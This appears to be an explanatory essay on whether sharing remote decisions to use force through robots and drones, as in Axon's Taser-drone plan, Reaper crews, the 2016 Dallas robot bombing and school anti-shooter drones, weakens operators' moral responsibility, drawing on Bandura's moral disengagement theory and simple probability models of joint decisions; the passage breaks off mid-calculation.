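# Shared remote decisions to use force through a robot, and whether they weaken moral responsibility

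## Who decides when a remotely operated robot uses force

A remotely operated robot that can use force is a drone or ground vehicle carrying something that can hurt a person, such as a Taser, pepper gel, a gun or an explosive. People control it from elsewhere, watching through its cameras. Armed forces have flown armed drones for more than two decades, and police forces and private security companies took up the idea later. Several people may share a single decision to use force. One may steer while another studies the video and a superior gives permission. Here, "remote operators" means all of these people, whether or not they trigger the weapon.

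People disagree about the effects of sharing a decision to use force. Some think each participant feels less culpable, so the group uses force more readily. Others think several people decide more carefully than one. Still others think the result depends on how the group reaches its decision, not only on its size.

The debate over one police product involves both the fear that sharing a decision weakens culpability and the trust in a second person's judgement. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the AI Ethics Board of Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, spent a year on the company's plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. Nine former members of that board wrote the paper with staff of the Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law that works on public oversight of police. The board considered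 using the device only in place of a gun. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often turn to a gun, and a flying Taser might save that person's life.

The board considered dehumanization among the possible harms. Friedman and colleagues summarise research on military drones, which found that people appear to a remote operator as figures on a screen and that teams often make the decision to use force. They report that some scholars warn these factors could diminish operators' sense of personal moral culpability and so lead to more force. Yet the board's list of safeguards included a "firing lock-out", which would keep an officer from firing the Taser until a supervisor had confirmed that the use of force complied with law and policy. Friedman and colleagues do not discuss whether involving a supervisor would add to the shared decision-making that concerns these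 scholars.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited pilot with every safeguard in place. Less than three weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never evaluated. Nine of the twelve members resigned, objecting to the surveillance the plan required and to Axon's failure to consult them, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The vote gives little support to the argument about culpability, because the majority's recorded reasons do not mention shared decisions. Those reasons were weak enforcement of police rules, uneven quality among some 18,000 agencies and the difficulty of vetting buyers.

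### How the decision can be arranged

When a robot has a single remote operator, that person watches the video, judges whether someone on the screen poses a threat, aims and fires without needing anyone else to agree. An ION drone without its lock-out could have worked like this.

Military crews divide the work of a strike. On an American Reaper, a large armed drone, the pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, while a sensor operator points the camera and can hold a laser on the target to guide the missile in its last seconds. Intelligence analysts, often at another base, watch the same video and help the crew identify targets by telling them what they think they see. A commander, or a controller acting for one, clears the strike before the pilot fires. The commander can therefore forbid a strike without touching the controls, while the pilot relies heavily on other people's reading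 of the scene.

The ION lock-out is a two-person rule, so force requires the consent of both an officer and a supervisor. The officer proposes to fire, and the supervisor checks whether the conditions in the agency's policy hold. If the policy allows the Taser only against armed suspects, for instance, the supervisor has to confirm that the suspect is armed. The lock then opens, and the officer decides whether to fire. The supervisor can block force but cannot start it. The board also ruled out standing instructions, such as an order to fire at everyone who holds a gun, so a person would have to decide each time.

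Approval can also come through the ordinary chain of command, with no lock on the weapon. In Dallas in July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers and then held out for hours inside a college building. Police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, later said he had asked his officers for a plan and approved the one they brought him. It was widely reported as the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The officers who devised the plan, the chief who approved it and whoever detonated the explosive all had a part in the killing, though only the chief had the authority to refuse.

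A group of monitors with equal votes is so far mostly hypothetical. Such a group needs a rule for combining its members' judgements into one decision, and the choice of rule can greatly affect how often it wrongly uses force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three monitors would wrongly judge force justified one time in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one of them may order force, the group wrongly uses it about 27 times in a hundred, since the chance that all three judge correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. Under majority rule, the figure is about 3 in a hundred, and if the vote must be unanimous, it is 1 in a thousand.

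Strict rules make a team more likely to fail to act when the threat is real. If each of three monitors independently recognises a genuine attacker nine times in ten, a team that must be unanimous fails to act about 27 times in a hundred. Three people who watch the same blurred video will probably tend to make the same mistake, so the protection against wrongful force would be weaker than if their errors were independent. Still, "a team decided" can describe a system that uses force more readily than one person would, or far less readily.

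### Felt, attributed and moral responsibility

Suppose an officer flies a Taser drone towards a man holding a phone that looks like a knife on video. A supervisor watching the same video wrongly confirms that he is armed, which unlocks the Taser, and the officer fires.

The officer may sleep soundly because he believes the supervisor had checked. His felt responsibility, or how culpable he considers himself, is then low. Investigators and journalists may still put most of the blame on him because he fired, or they may put it on the supervisor. The blame or punishment that other people assign is attributed responsibility. Moral responsibility concerns whether either of them actually deserves blame. This depends on factors such as how clear the video was, how much time they had and whether the supervisor really looked, not on how the officer feels or whom others blame.

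The warning about shared decisions is that they make people feel less culpable, and that people who feel less culpable will use force more often. This could be true even if every member of the team remained fully blameworthy, and it could be false even if outsiders struggled to work out whom to blame. Evidence about how guilty people feel therefore does not show who deserves punishment. Axon had proposed logs of all activity on the device, which would help investigators assign blame after the fact. Such logs would not show whether anyone felt responsible, and their effect on an officer's state of mind beforehand is much less certain.

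Legal liability is separate from moral responsibility. Friedman and colleagues point out that American police officers almost never pay settlements or judgments themselves, because their employers do. Justin Marston, who heads Campus Guardian Angel, a private Texas company that flies drones against school shooters, acknowledged to DroneLife (2025) that many questions about legal liability remained open. His company carries insurance of up to $5 million for each injury that a flash grenade or pepper round causes to a bystander, according to The Washington Times (2025). An insurance payment compensates the injured person but may not establish which member of the team was at fault.

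### Distance and the number of deciders

The scholars' warning, as relayed in the ION paper, combines two facts about drone warfare, that the target appears as an image on a screen and that a team makes the decision. The debate often treats them as one, perhaps because military drones combine both, but either can occur without the other.

| | One person decides | Several people decide |
|---|---|---|
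| At the scene | An officer with a hand-held Taser | An officer who flies a Taser drone within sight of the suspect and needs a supervisor's confirmation |
| At a distance | A lone officer who controls an armed robot by video | A Reaper crew with its analysts and commander |

The ION safeguards treated distance and shared decisions separately, though the board did not put it in those terms. The board wanted officers to be on the scene and, unless it would endanger them, to have both the drone and the suspect in direct view before firing. The lock-out added a second person, a supervisor, to the decision. An agency could adopt either measure without the other. The safeguards do not specify where the supervisor must be, so a supervisor some miles away could be judging from video while the officer sees the suspect directly.

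Some criticism is about distance, though it sounds like an objection to shared decisions. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, expects officers to overuse armed drones because force becomes "very easy and remote and low-risk". That would apply just as well to an officer working alone, so if he is right, removing the supervisor would not reduce the overuse.

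Simply having the weapon can also lead officers to use more force. Axon paid for a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which officers fire at close range. Friedman and colleagues report that one of the studies found overall use of force in Chicago rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no fall in the use of guns, though incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts that included officers with Tasers, but the weapons were not assigned at random, so more aggressive officers may have volunteered first. A third study, in Las Vegas, suggested that officers used Tasers in place of both intermediate and stronger force, but it took place in training, where nobody was in danger.

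This evidence is mixed, and none of it involves robots, but it affects how to interpret a rise in force after a police department buys armed drones. The cause might be the shared decision or the distance, but it might equally be that officers now have a weapon they think is unlikely to kill. A fair test of the effect of sharing decisions would have to hold the other two factors constant.

### What is in use in late 2026

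Many countries have armed military drones in service, but Axon has not disclosed any police use of its Taser drone. When Axon announced the drone in June 2022, it promised a remotely operated device that could incapacitate a shooter in under 60 seconds. It paused the work within days, after the resignations, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, was soon trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to support the idea.

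In November 2026, Axon said it would invest another $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio, raising its stake to about 37%, and become Skydio's exclusive distributor in the United States and Canada. CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026) describes drones that reach emergencies before officers do and does not mention weapons. The deal gives Axon a large fleet business to which it could one day add a Taser, but it is not evidence that the company has revived ION. Axon's pause also does not rule out that a police force somewhere has armed a drone.

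The clearest civilian case of remote force by a team is Campus Guardian Angel, which CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) calls Mithril Defense. The company keeps its drones in boxes inside schools and flies them from Austin. In May 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) counted eight schools in Florida and Georgia that planned to try the system, and CBS News added Colorado in July. Deltona High School in Florida has 13 boxes of three drones each, more than 1,000 miles from the pilots, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that by October Deltona was using the system, at least five other schools were not yet using it, and no one had used it in a real shooting.

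When a teacher raises an alarm, the team in Austin confirms the threat, launches the drones and orders the attacker over a loudspeaker to surrender. If that fails, the pilots can use sirens and pepper spray and finally ram the attacker. FindLaw mentions an alleged discussion of adding Tasers and pellet guns, which the school reportedly refused for fear of hitting the wrong person. The company wants to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of the alarm and incapacitate him within about a minute.

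In GovTech's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*, Marston said a response team has 11 members, four of them pilots; The Washington Times reported 12 members. One member tracks the threat and another picks the best camera angles. Liaisons talk to police and to people in the school. A tactical commander, typically a veteran of hostage rescue, directs the pilots, who each fly one drone. At an exercise in Austin, Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, observed the operations centre relaying information from its feeds to the pilots as events unfolded.

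These accounts give the size of the team but not how many members must agree before a drone sprays or rams someone, or whether a pilot needs the commander's approval first. With four pilots flying drones, the gap is serious. If each pilot may act on his own judgement, the system resembles the permissive rule under which any one of several people can start using force, but if all four must wait for the commander, it is much closer to a military crew.

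Accounts of who outside the team must consent have also changed. In November 2025 The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force. That month Coral Springs News' *Broward schools picked for drone program aimed at stopping shooters* described a mobile app through which the operators ask police and school officers for permission. But in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the company's director of tactical operations, Khristof Oborski, said that if the attacker is already shooting people, the team goes straight to pepper gel or impact. By October, according to Roebuck, the company's position was that it would ask police before using force but would not wait for them in an emergency.

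The company may have loosened its rule over that year, or the earlier description may have left out an exception that already existed. The exception could cover most uses of force, because schools are buying the system for emergencies. The timetable also allows only about 45 seconds between reaching the attacker and the target time for incapacitating him. In that time, an officer who may be running towards gunfire would have to see a request on a phone and answer it. ION's lock-out would have prevented the weapon from firing until a supervisor responded. The published accounts of the school drones describe no such lock, and according to the October account, the team in Austin can use force before anyone at the school has agreed to it.

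## The view that sharing weakens the sense of culpability

If one of Campus Guardian Angel's pilots rammed the wrong student with a drone, he could blame his colleagues by saying that the person tracking the threat had followed the wrong boy, or that the commander had told him to go ahead. People who distrust shared decisions think such excuses do harm even before the pilot acts, because a pilot who expects to share the blame has less reason to hesitate.

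Much of the psychology behind this view comes from Albert Bandura of Stanford University. He argued in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017) that group decisions help people distance themselves from bad outcomes: "The group becomes the faceless agent with no one feeling personally responsible." He thought drone warfare also spreads responsibility because it divides destructive work into small pieces that each look harmless alone.

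### From divided work to more force

Take a drone crew watching a truck that may be carrying fighters. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The military divides the work among an analyst, a commander, a sensor operator and a pilot.
2. Each person regards only one part of this as his or her own doing. The analyst thinks she merely described what was on the screen.
3. Each can point to someone else who watched, advised or approved.
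4. Each therefore expects to feel less guilty if the truck turns out to be full of civilians.
5. Expected guilt was one of the things holding them back, so they are now less restrained.
6. The crew fires more often, or checks less carefully before it fires.

This view is mostly a claim about psychology. Researchers could investigate whether crew members disown everything outside their own part, whether they expect less guilt, and whether that makes them readier to fire. The moral questions are whether pointing to a colleague is a good excuse and whether any extra force that results is wrong. A pilot has a decent excuse if the analyst concealed her doubts, but not if he heard them and ignored them. More force is not always worse, because a crew that is too afraid of guilt might fail to protect troops under attack.

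For sharing the decision to weaken a pilot's restraint, he must also expect, before he fires, to feel less guilt. Excuses he thinks of only afterward cannot have made him less restrained when he fired.

Even a modest drop in expected guilt could change the decision in doubtful cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer puts the benefit of firing at 2 and the guilt of shooting a harmless man at 10. Alone, he fires only if he thinks the chance that the man is harmless is below 20%, because at 20% the expected guilt (0.2 × 10) equals the benefit. If sharing the decision with a supervisor halves the guilt each of them expects, the officer fires and the supervisor approves at any chance below 40%. If they watch the same video and both put the chance at 30%, they shoot the man, though neither would have done so alone.

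In this example, requiring two people to consent makes force more likely, whereas the same requirement made wrongful force much rarer among monitors who err independently. This increase depends on the assumption that people who share a decision divide the guilt between them. Two people can each feel fully responsible for the same act, and if the officer and the supervisor both do, the limit stays at 20%.

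Guilt is also only one of several restraints. Bandura mentioned international law alongside guilt, and a police officer may worry about losing his job. Where a commander enforces strict rules, crews might feel much less guilty without firing more often.

### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

Bandura's theory is about people who have moral standards and usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. He identified eight ways they switch off this self-condemnation for particular acts while keeping their standards in the rest of their lives, and he called these moral disengagement. In the table below, "touchdown" is military slang that Bandura reports, and the other quotations are invented.

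| What people reinterpret | Mechanism | How it might appear in drone warfare |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | "This strike will save lives" |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | "A ground war would kill far more people" |
| The act | Euphemistic language | Calling a successful strike a "touchdown" |
| Their own part | Displacement of responsibility | "The commander cleared it" |
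| Their own part | Diffusion of responsibility | "We all agreed on it" |
| The harm | Ignoring or minimising the effects | "Hardly any civilians died" |
| The victim | Dehumanisation | Regarding enemies as animals |
| The victim | Blaming the victim | "He chose to live next to a militant" |

Displacement means passing responsibility to someone else, usually a superior, while diffusion means spreading it among so many people that each bears little. An officer who fires because a supervisor unlocked the Taser can displace responsibility onto the supervisor. Three monitors with equal votes have no superior to blame and would have to rely on diffusion. A lone operator with no superior could still use the other six mechanisms of moral disengagement. So even if researchers found that drone crews were morally disengaged, they would have to show that sharing the decision was the cause.

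Bandura's examples of shared responsibility mostly involve officials far above the crew. Under rules that the Obama administration released, government lawyers approved the legality of strikes, and the CIA and the Defense Department nominated the people to be killed. The president had to approve a killing if the target was an American citizen or if top officials disagreed. A lawyer in that process may never see the target, and checking a legal argument can easily seem harmless on its own. Releasing a missile at people on a screen is harder to see that way. Bandura's point about dividing work into small pieces therefore seems to fit officials better than pilots. It might also fit an ION supervisor who thinks of the job as checking that a policy's conditions are met.

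He conceded that secrecy left few details available about how drone decisions were made or what pilots thought. He inferred that pilots switch their morals off at work and on again at home, since they kill during a shift and then go back to their families. But a pilot who felt fully responsible for every strike and believed each one was justified could live the same way.

Part of Bandura's account is also hard to reconcile with diffusion. He wrote that people absolve themselves of civilian deaths by displacing and diffusing responsibility, but also that video of dead women and children haunted drone pilots, while the deaths of combatants did not distress them. If so, believing that a killing was justified protected pilots better than belonging to a team did. They might have felt even worse without the team, but Bandura had no comparison with people who killed alone. Researchers can make that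 comparison in the laboratory, but only with much milder harm.

### The cubicle warrior

In 2010 two Dutch scholars, Royakkers and van Est, argued from Bandura's theory that nobody can reasonably hold a "cubicle warrior" responsible for his decisions, using the term for a soldier who fights from behind a computer. The essay *Drone Personnel* (2017) quotes their claim that operators are "morally disengaged" from their lethal acts and places it in a debate about distance and violence that goes back at least to Hannah Arendt in 1963.

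Royakkers and van Est start from a common account of responsibility, on which people are responsible for a decision only if they made it freely and knowingly. The remote operator, or "cubicle warrior", can kill from safety with little effort. His controls resemble a computer game, and his targets are shapes on a display. In their view, this conditions him to see the enemy as less than human, until he is no longer fully aware of what a strike does to people. They conclude that he does not decide knowingly, as responsibility requires.

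They expected the problem to get worse. Militaries might show operators more abstract images to spare them stress. Software might judge whether a strike was lawful, leaving the operator to monitor decisions he no longer made. The pace of war might also leave him no time to think. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) return to the first two worries in *Lethal Military Robots*, citing Cummings's suggestion that such software could form a "moral buffer", allowing operators to tell themselves that the robot had made the decision.

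The weak point in this view is the step from feeling less responsible to being less responsible. An operator may have an excuse if he does not know that his missile will kill a family, but not if he knows and feels little. Most of what Bandura describes is closer to the second case. Royakkers and van Est imagine an extreme case in which an operator kills real people while believing he is playing a game. He would be innocent if he had no reason to suspect the truth. But today's operators know that they are at war, even if the screen makes it easy not to dwell on it.

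Even real ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver reading his phone does not see the child he hits, and people blame him for not looking. Royakkers and van Est accept that the test includes what a person should have known, which makes their conclusion harder to reach. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report a similar reply from the philosopher Leveringhaus. He holds that an operator who lacks moral awareness must still take adequate steps to learn the relevant facts. An operator who does not take those steps can be negligent if he relies on technology that endangers innocent people.

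Dulled feelings can't be a full excuse, because a torturer could then make himself innocent by learning to think of his prisoners as animals. Conditioning may still be a reason to blame an operator somewhat less and other people more. An operator whose superiors chose a display that numbed him seems less blameworthy than one who numbed himself, and the superiors deserve blame too. But this doesn't show that holding the operator responsible is unreasonable.

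The cubicle warrior's problems also come mainly from screens and software, so an operator working alone would have them too. The argument applies to shared decisions only if another person can serve as the moral buffer. This is plausible, since an officer might trust a supervisor's confirmation as readily as a computer's. Unlike a computer, though, a supervisor can be blamed afterwards and may hesitate for that reason.

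One of the argument's most vivid pieces of evidence is also doubtful. Both the 2010 paper and the 2018 chapter quote a drone operator as saying the work was "like a video game". But Wall and Monahan (2011), in *Surveillance and violence from afar*, attribute the same remark to an analyst who had served at a headquarters in Qatar, and they present him as one of the soldiers who watched drone footage far from the front. If they are right, the remark came from someone who watched the footage, so it is weak evidence of how people feel when they fire.

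### The scholars behind the ION warning

Friedman and colleagues cite four works for the warning about operators' sense of culpability. One of them, an article by Wall and Monahan, is about distance. Wall and Monahan use "the drone stare" to mean a kind of surveillance that strips away people's context, including details that might make a viewer hesitate. They quote a journalist who watched drone operators on the Mexican border and wrote that everyone looked "like germs, like ants" from 15,000 feet. They also cite pilots who said that firing a missile took up to 17 steps, including entering data in a pull-down window. Wall and Monahan think this routine turns living people into coordinates.

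The seventeen steps might equally give a crew time to reconsider. Wall and Monahan could not tell, because they worked from press reports and social theory and tested neither possibility. They do not claim that deciding as a team makes anyone feel less guilty.

Another of the four, *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017), reviews research on what armed drones may do to the people who operate them and to the communities they target. It found that psychological research was limited and that most of the discussion had taken place in policy, law and ethics, often among organisations with an interest in defending or condemning drones. If psychologists knew so little about drone operators in general, they probably knew little about whether a crew feels less guilty than one person would.

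The remaining two are Kyle Stelmack's *Weaponized Police Drones and Their Effect on Police Use of Force* (2015), a law journal note, and Olsthoorn and Royakkers's *Risks and Robots* (2011), an ethics paper. Work of either kind rarely includes experiments. In their 2018 chapter on the subject, Olsthoorn and Royakkers gave shared responsibility one sentence in their discussion of operators, citing Bandura, and wrote far more about screens and software.

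Royakkers and Olsthoorn raise "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out each person's share of responsibility when many people contributed to a bad outcome. This is mainly a problem for investigators, because a sensor operator may feel terribly guilty even if no inquiry could determine his share.

The warning about teams therefore seems to rest more on Bandura's general theory than on any study of drone crews. The ION board was still right to consider the warning. Direct evidence could not exist because nobody had yet put the weapon into service, and a plausible risk of excessive force is worth taking seriously before a pilot programme begins.

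### Watching a target for hours

Some drone operators say the job brings them closer to their targets. A fighter pilot can drop a bomb at more than 500 miles an hour and fly away without seeing what it did. Former F-16 pilots quoted by Wall and Monahan found drones more vivid and personal because they watched the missile all the way to impact. Crews often stay to record the aftermath. Johnston Huntington and Eckert (2022) argue that operators come to know their targets intimately, which may even make the operators more emotionally vulnerable. According to *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, physical and psychological distance historically grew together. Drones may have separated them by sending detailed video to people thousands of miles away.

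Operators who feel this involved in a death are unlikely to regard it as somebody else's business, but they may still feel that somebody else decided it. A nurse who has cared for a dying man for weeks may grieve when his doctors withdraw treatment, and still regard the decision as entirely the doctors'. An analyst who has followed a man's daily life could feel the same about a commander's order to kill him, even if the commander looked at the screen for only a few minutes.

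When surveillance is long, the people who watch a target can be different from those who decide to fire. Wall and Monahan quote an operator who said he could bring in a fresh crew and another aircraft and stay with a target until the time was right. A pilot who has just come on shift might then fire at someone whom others have watched all day.

Drone pilots sometimes feel involved with the troops they are supporting rather than with the person who might be shot. One of the former F-16 pilots felt more connected to the fight because he was in contact with troops under fire. Another drone pilot described hearing gunfire behind a breathless soldier on the radio. Feeling close to those soldiers could make a pilot more willing to kill the people attacking them.

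Surveys of distress cannot establish whether sharing a decision weakens the sense of culpability, because they do not record whose decision an upset operator thought it was. Researchers would have to ask about distress and ownership of the decision separately. Some evidence suggests that operators do feel the decision is theirs. University of Colorado Boulder's *Annotated Bibliography on UAVs and the Social Sciences* summarises work by Peter Asaro, based on medical documents and interviews, that describes drone operators as bearing greater responsibility and therefore a greater emotional burden. Bandura's idea of the faceless group would suggest the opposite, though this evidence does not compare crews with people who decide alone.

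Involvement might also restrain people who do not think the decision is theirs. A sensor operator who dreads watching a child die may speak up about a figure near the truck, even if he is certain that the commander will bear the blame. The argument that dividing the work leads to more force depends on guilt being the restraint that matters, so it would be weaker if dread could also restrain people to some extent.

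How much of this applies outside the military depends on how long the operators watch. An officer flying a Taser drone during a long standoff might learn something about the man on the screen. In a school there would be almost no time for that, so Campus Guardian Angel's pilots would mostly lack whatever restraint comes from hours of watching.

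## The view that joint decisions are more careful

Even if a pilot has not watched a target for long, a colleague may object to a strike. The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes a British Reaper crew about to kill a man in Afghanistan whom more than one intelligence source had identified as a Taliban fighter. The crew had legal clearance, but as they prepared to release the weapon, the sensor operator thought he glimpsed someone else entering the picture. The pilot had not seen anyone else. Their rules still allowed them to fire, but they talked it over and called off the attack.

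The pilot would presumably have fired if acting alone. One incident can't show how often this happens, and a crew in which both people missed a passer-by would have no such incident to report. But the incident does show how a joint decision could be more careful than one made by either person alone.

### What a second person adds

A second person may know something the first does not. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a case in Chula Vista, California, where police send camera drones to emergency calls. Someone had reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the responding officers. The operator could help because the camera gave him a different view of the scene from theirs. The paper also imagines mental health professionals watching the live video to decide whether a person in crisis needs an ambulance, a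 social worker or the police. They might recognise illness in movements that an officer takes for a threat.

Having to give reasons may also slow a hasty choice. Isaacs and colleagues propose a supervisor's lock like the ION board's. An officer who has to tell a supervisor what the suspect is holding must first look at the suspect's hands. An officer deciding alone might fire because of a vague feeling of danger, but that feeling is hard to turn into a request. The benefit would shrink if officers learned which phrase always gets approval.

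The second person is also a witness. Moran (2015) argued in *Armed police drones* that properly monitored drone operators would not be able to shoot people in the back, plant weapons or invent testimony. A recording would deter much of this even if the operator worked alone, so only part of the benefit comes from sharing the decision.

A colleague's doubts help only if he voices them. *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* warns that operators might feel pressure to go ahead with a killing when colleagues and commanders are watching. It proposes letting operators refuse to take part in an authorised strike, to protect them from moral injury, meaning lasting distress at having acted against their conscience. A refusal would also protect the target if it stopped the strike, but much less if another operator took over.

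Isaacs and colleagues leave open whether joint decisions are safer. They repeat the warning about personal culpability, but say that when several officers decide together in a calmer setting, "cooler heads may well prevail", and they call for more study. They offer no evidence that cooler heads would prevail. All three also worked on the ION paper, so the two publications are not independent support for the supervisor's lock. They see a strong case for never arming police robots, and suggest the lock for places that arm them anyway.

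### Calm, time and the Dallas debate

The phrase about cooler heads refers both to the calmer setting that distance provides and to several people deciding together. Most people who expect remote force to be used more carefully are talking about the effect of distance.

After the Dallas killing in 2016, Sean Bielat, whose company sells robots to police, said in Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives* that an officer who enters a room with an armed adversary has no choice but to shoot, whereas a robot puts time and space between them. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, reasoned that officers who think they are in danger can panic, and suggested this may have happened when a policeman killed Philando Castile, a black motorist, shortly before the Dallas attack. An officer in a control room does not have to shoot to save himself.

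Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made a similar argument in Defense One's *The Inventor of the Taser and the Body Cam* (2021), comparing Taser drones with armed officers "surging on adrenaline" as they run through a door. Smith and Bielat both had products to sell. Scherer, who did not, also worried that police would use remote force more routinely because it put them at so little risk.

An officer alone at the controls would be just as safe and have just as much time. Smith's separate point about joint decisions was that a commanding officer could be required to approve each use. The Dallas debate included little discussion of this kind. Blair, quoted in PBS's *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*, noted that police snipers also get authorisation, but he was explaining who is responsible for the shot and who for the command. He did not say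 that the chain of command improves anyone's judgement.

The claim that distance brings calm is open to dispute. In the Dallas debate, a contributor to the politics blog Duck of Minerva replied that a robot feels no fear but its operator is still in a stressful situation. The contributor cited experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene on whether people would kill one man to save five. Only 31% approved of pushing him off a footbridge by hand, compared with 59% for using a switch and 63% for using a switch from far away. The contributor took this as evidence that distance makes people readier to use force. But nearly all of the difference comes from using a switch instead of one's hands, and distance adds only four percentage points. The larger effect doesn't distinguish a robot's operator from a police officer with a gun, since neither pushes anyone by hand.

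People who decide calmly might not use less force. Ken Williams, a former homicide detective, told Mic he feared that robots would let police make cold decisions in advance about who lives or dies. People deciding from a distance can also have less information. Friedman and colleagues point out that officers at the scene may be better placed to negotiate with a hostage-taker or read a suspect's demeanour.

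Still, distance can make a joint decision possible, because an officer flying a drone can sometimes wait for a supervisor when an officer facing a raised gun could not. How long the remote officer can wait depends on who else is in danger. In a school shooting, for example, the officer is safe but the pupils are still at risk. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* observes that deadly encounters rarely leave police time to contemplate every step.

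Police in Dallas had hours, which was unusual. Connecticut Public's *Robot Used By Dallas Police To Kill Gunman Sparks Debate* (2016) reports that Brown, the police chief, ended long negotiations after the gunman said how many more people he wanted to kill. Brown then asked his officers for a plan, but he seems to have been asking how to end the standoff, not whether to kill the man. A group asked only how to end a standoff may work carefully on the method without ever reconsidering the decision to kill. Brown did explain that he rejected a sniper shot because it would have exposed officers to gunfire. A reader of the Duck of Minerva post noted that a robot able to carry a bomb can usually carry tear gas.

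### The military case for more eyes

Military writers have argued that a larger group decides better. *Clearing the Air* (Lewis, 2013) describes how one or two junior officers usually make the final decision to fire from a manned aircraft. Drone crews mostly need approval from senior officers, who see the same sensor feeds and can consult lawyers and intelligence staff. Lewis, a law professor who once flew F-14s for the US Navy, thought these "additional sets of eyes" made strikes much more likely to comply with the law.

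His comparison is useful because jet pilots in Afghanistan were nearly as safe from the enemy as drone crews. Lewis notes that nobody had shot down a coalition jet there. But drones can watch for much longer than jets and usually carry smaller weapons, and either difference might spare civilians without any help from a senior officer.

Lewis also cites counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in which civilians made up about a fifth of the people killed by drones in 2008–2011, but under 4% of those killed in Pakistan between January 2012 and November 2013. He attributes much of this drop to crews attacking vehicles instead of family compounds, and notes that strikes on unidentified groups became rarer. He does not say that more people began to approve each strike. The drop is therefore evidence of better tactics, but only weak evidence that joint decisions are more careful.

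Some supporters argue from the number of people involved. Lieutenant Colonel Bruce Black, who managed the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper programme, said in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Debates under way on combat drones* (2011) that about 180 people take part in each drone mission and that this brings "more ethical oversight". According to Gizmodo's *Are drones more ethical killing machines*, the journalist William Saletan cited a similar figure and also claimed that a drone pilot can think more clearly. Many of the people counted probably never judge the target. The Conversation lists software writers, airframe technicians and armourers among the specialists a Reaper needs. An armourer cannot object to a strike on a particular person because he never sees that person.

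Shifts can also inflate the count of people who share a decision. Elizabeth Quintana of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told Army Technology that drones are better monitored because crews work eight-hour shifts while the aircraft stays up for as long as 24 hours. Fresh crews should be more alert, but having three crews work in turn does not mean that all three agreed on a strike.

The staff's contributions to the decision are better evidence of a real check. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette how a backup team asks for a computer forecast of the damage before anyone fires. The forecast may reveal a danger to people next door that is hard to judge from video. Hayden said the team calls it the "bug splat". The check could save lives, but its name encourages the dehumanisation Bandura warned about.

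The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further, suggesting that officers and human rights lawyers could oversee every lethal decision by a drone, according to the blog The Other Side of History. Even if drones make this possible, armed forces might not appoint such lawyers or listen to them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's majority vote is more accurate than its individual members. Suppose three people watch a video of a man, and each correctly judges whether he is a threat 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely.

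If three people each judge correctly with probability 0.8, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.384, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five people the figure is 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

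The theorem requires each person to be right more often than not. If dim video makes phones look so much like guns that each viewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger group is right even less often.

### Two operators who must both consent

The ION lock-out and military clearance require each person's consent rather than a majority vote. Suppose an officer and a supervisor each wrongly see a threat in 10% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of harmless cases, so requiring the supervisor's consent prevents nine out of ten of the wrongful uses of force that the officer would have made alone.

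Two people who watch the same video will share some errors, and statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which here runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for people who always err together. If each person errs with probability q, the chance that both do is:

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is how often two errors would coincide by luck, and the second is the extra overlap. With q at 10% and r at 0.5, the pair wrongly uses force in 5.5% of harmless cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The rate is the same if the supervisor copies the officer in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, because the pair's error rate is 10% when the supervisor copies and 1% when they judge independently, which averages 5.5%.

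Lewis describes an error that additional observers would probably have missed. After a first missile, crews kept the camera zoomed in to see whether the target was dead. People running to help were outside the picture, and a second missile sometimes hit them. A senior officer watching the same feed would not have seen them either. Lewis says new procedures solved the problem. Other observers thought the crews were attacking rescuers deliberately, which would mean this was not an error of perception.

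### When each relies on the other

So far the officer and the supervisor are as careful together as they would be alone. Suppose instead that each relaxes because the other is checking. The pair loses its whole advantage once it wrongly uses force in 10% of harmless cases, as a single careful operator would. With r at 0.5, that happens when:

q² + 0.5q(1 − q) = 0.1

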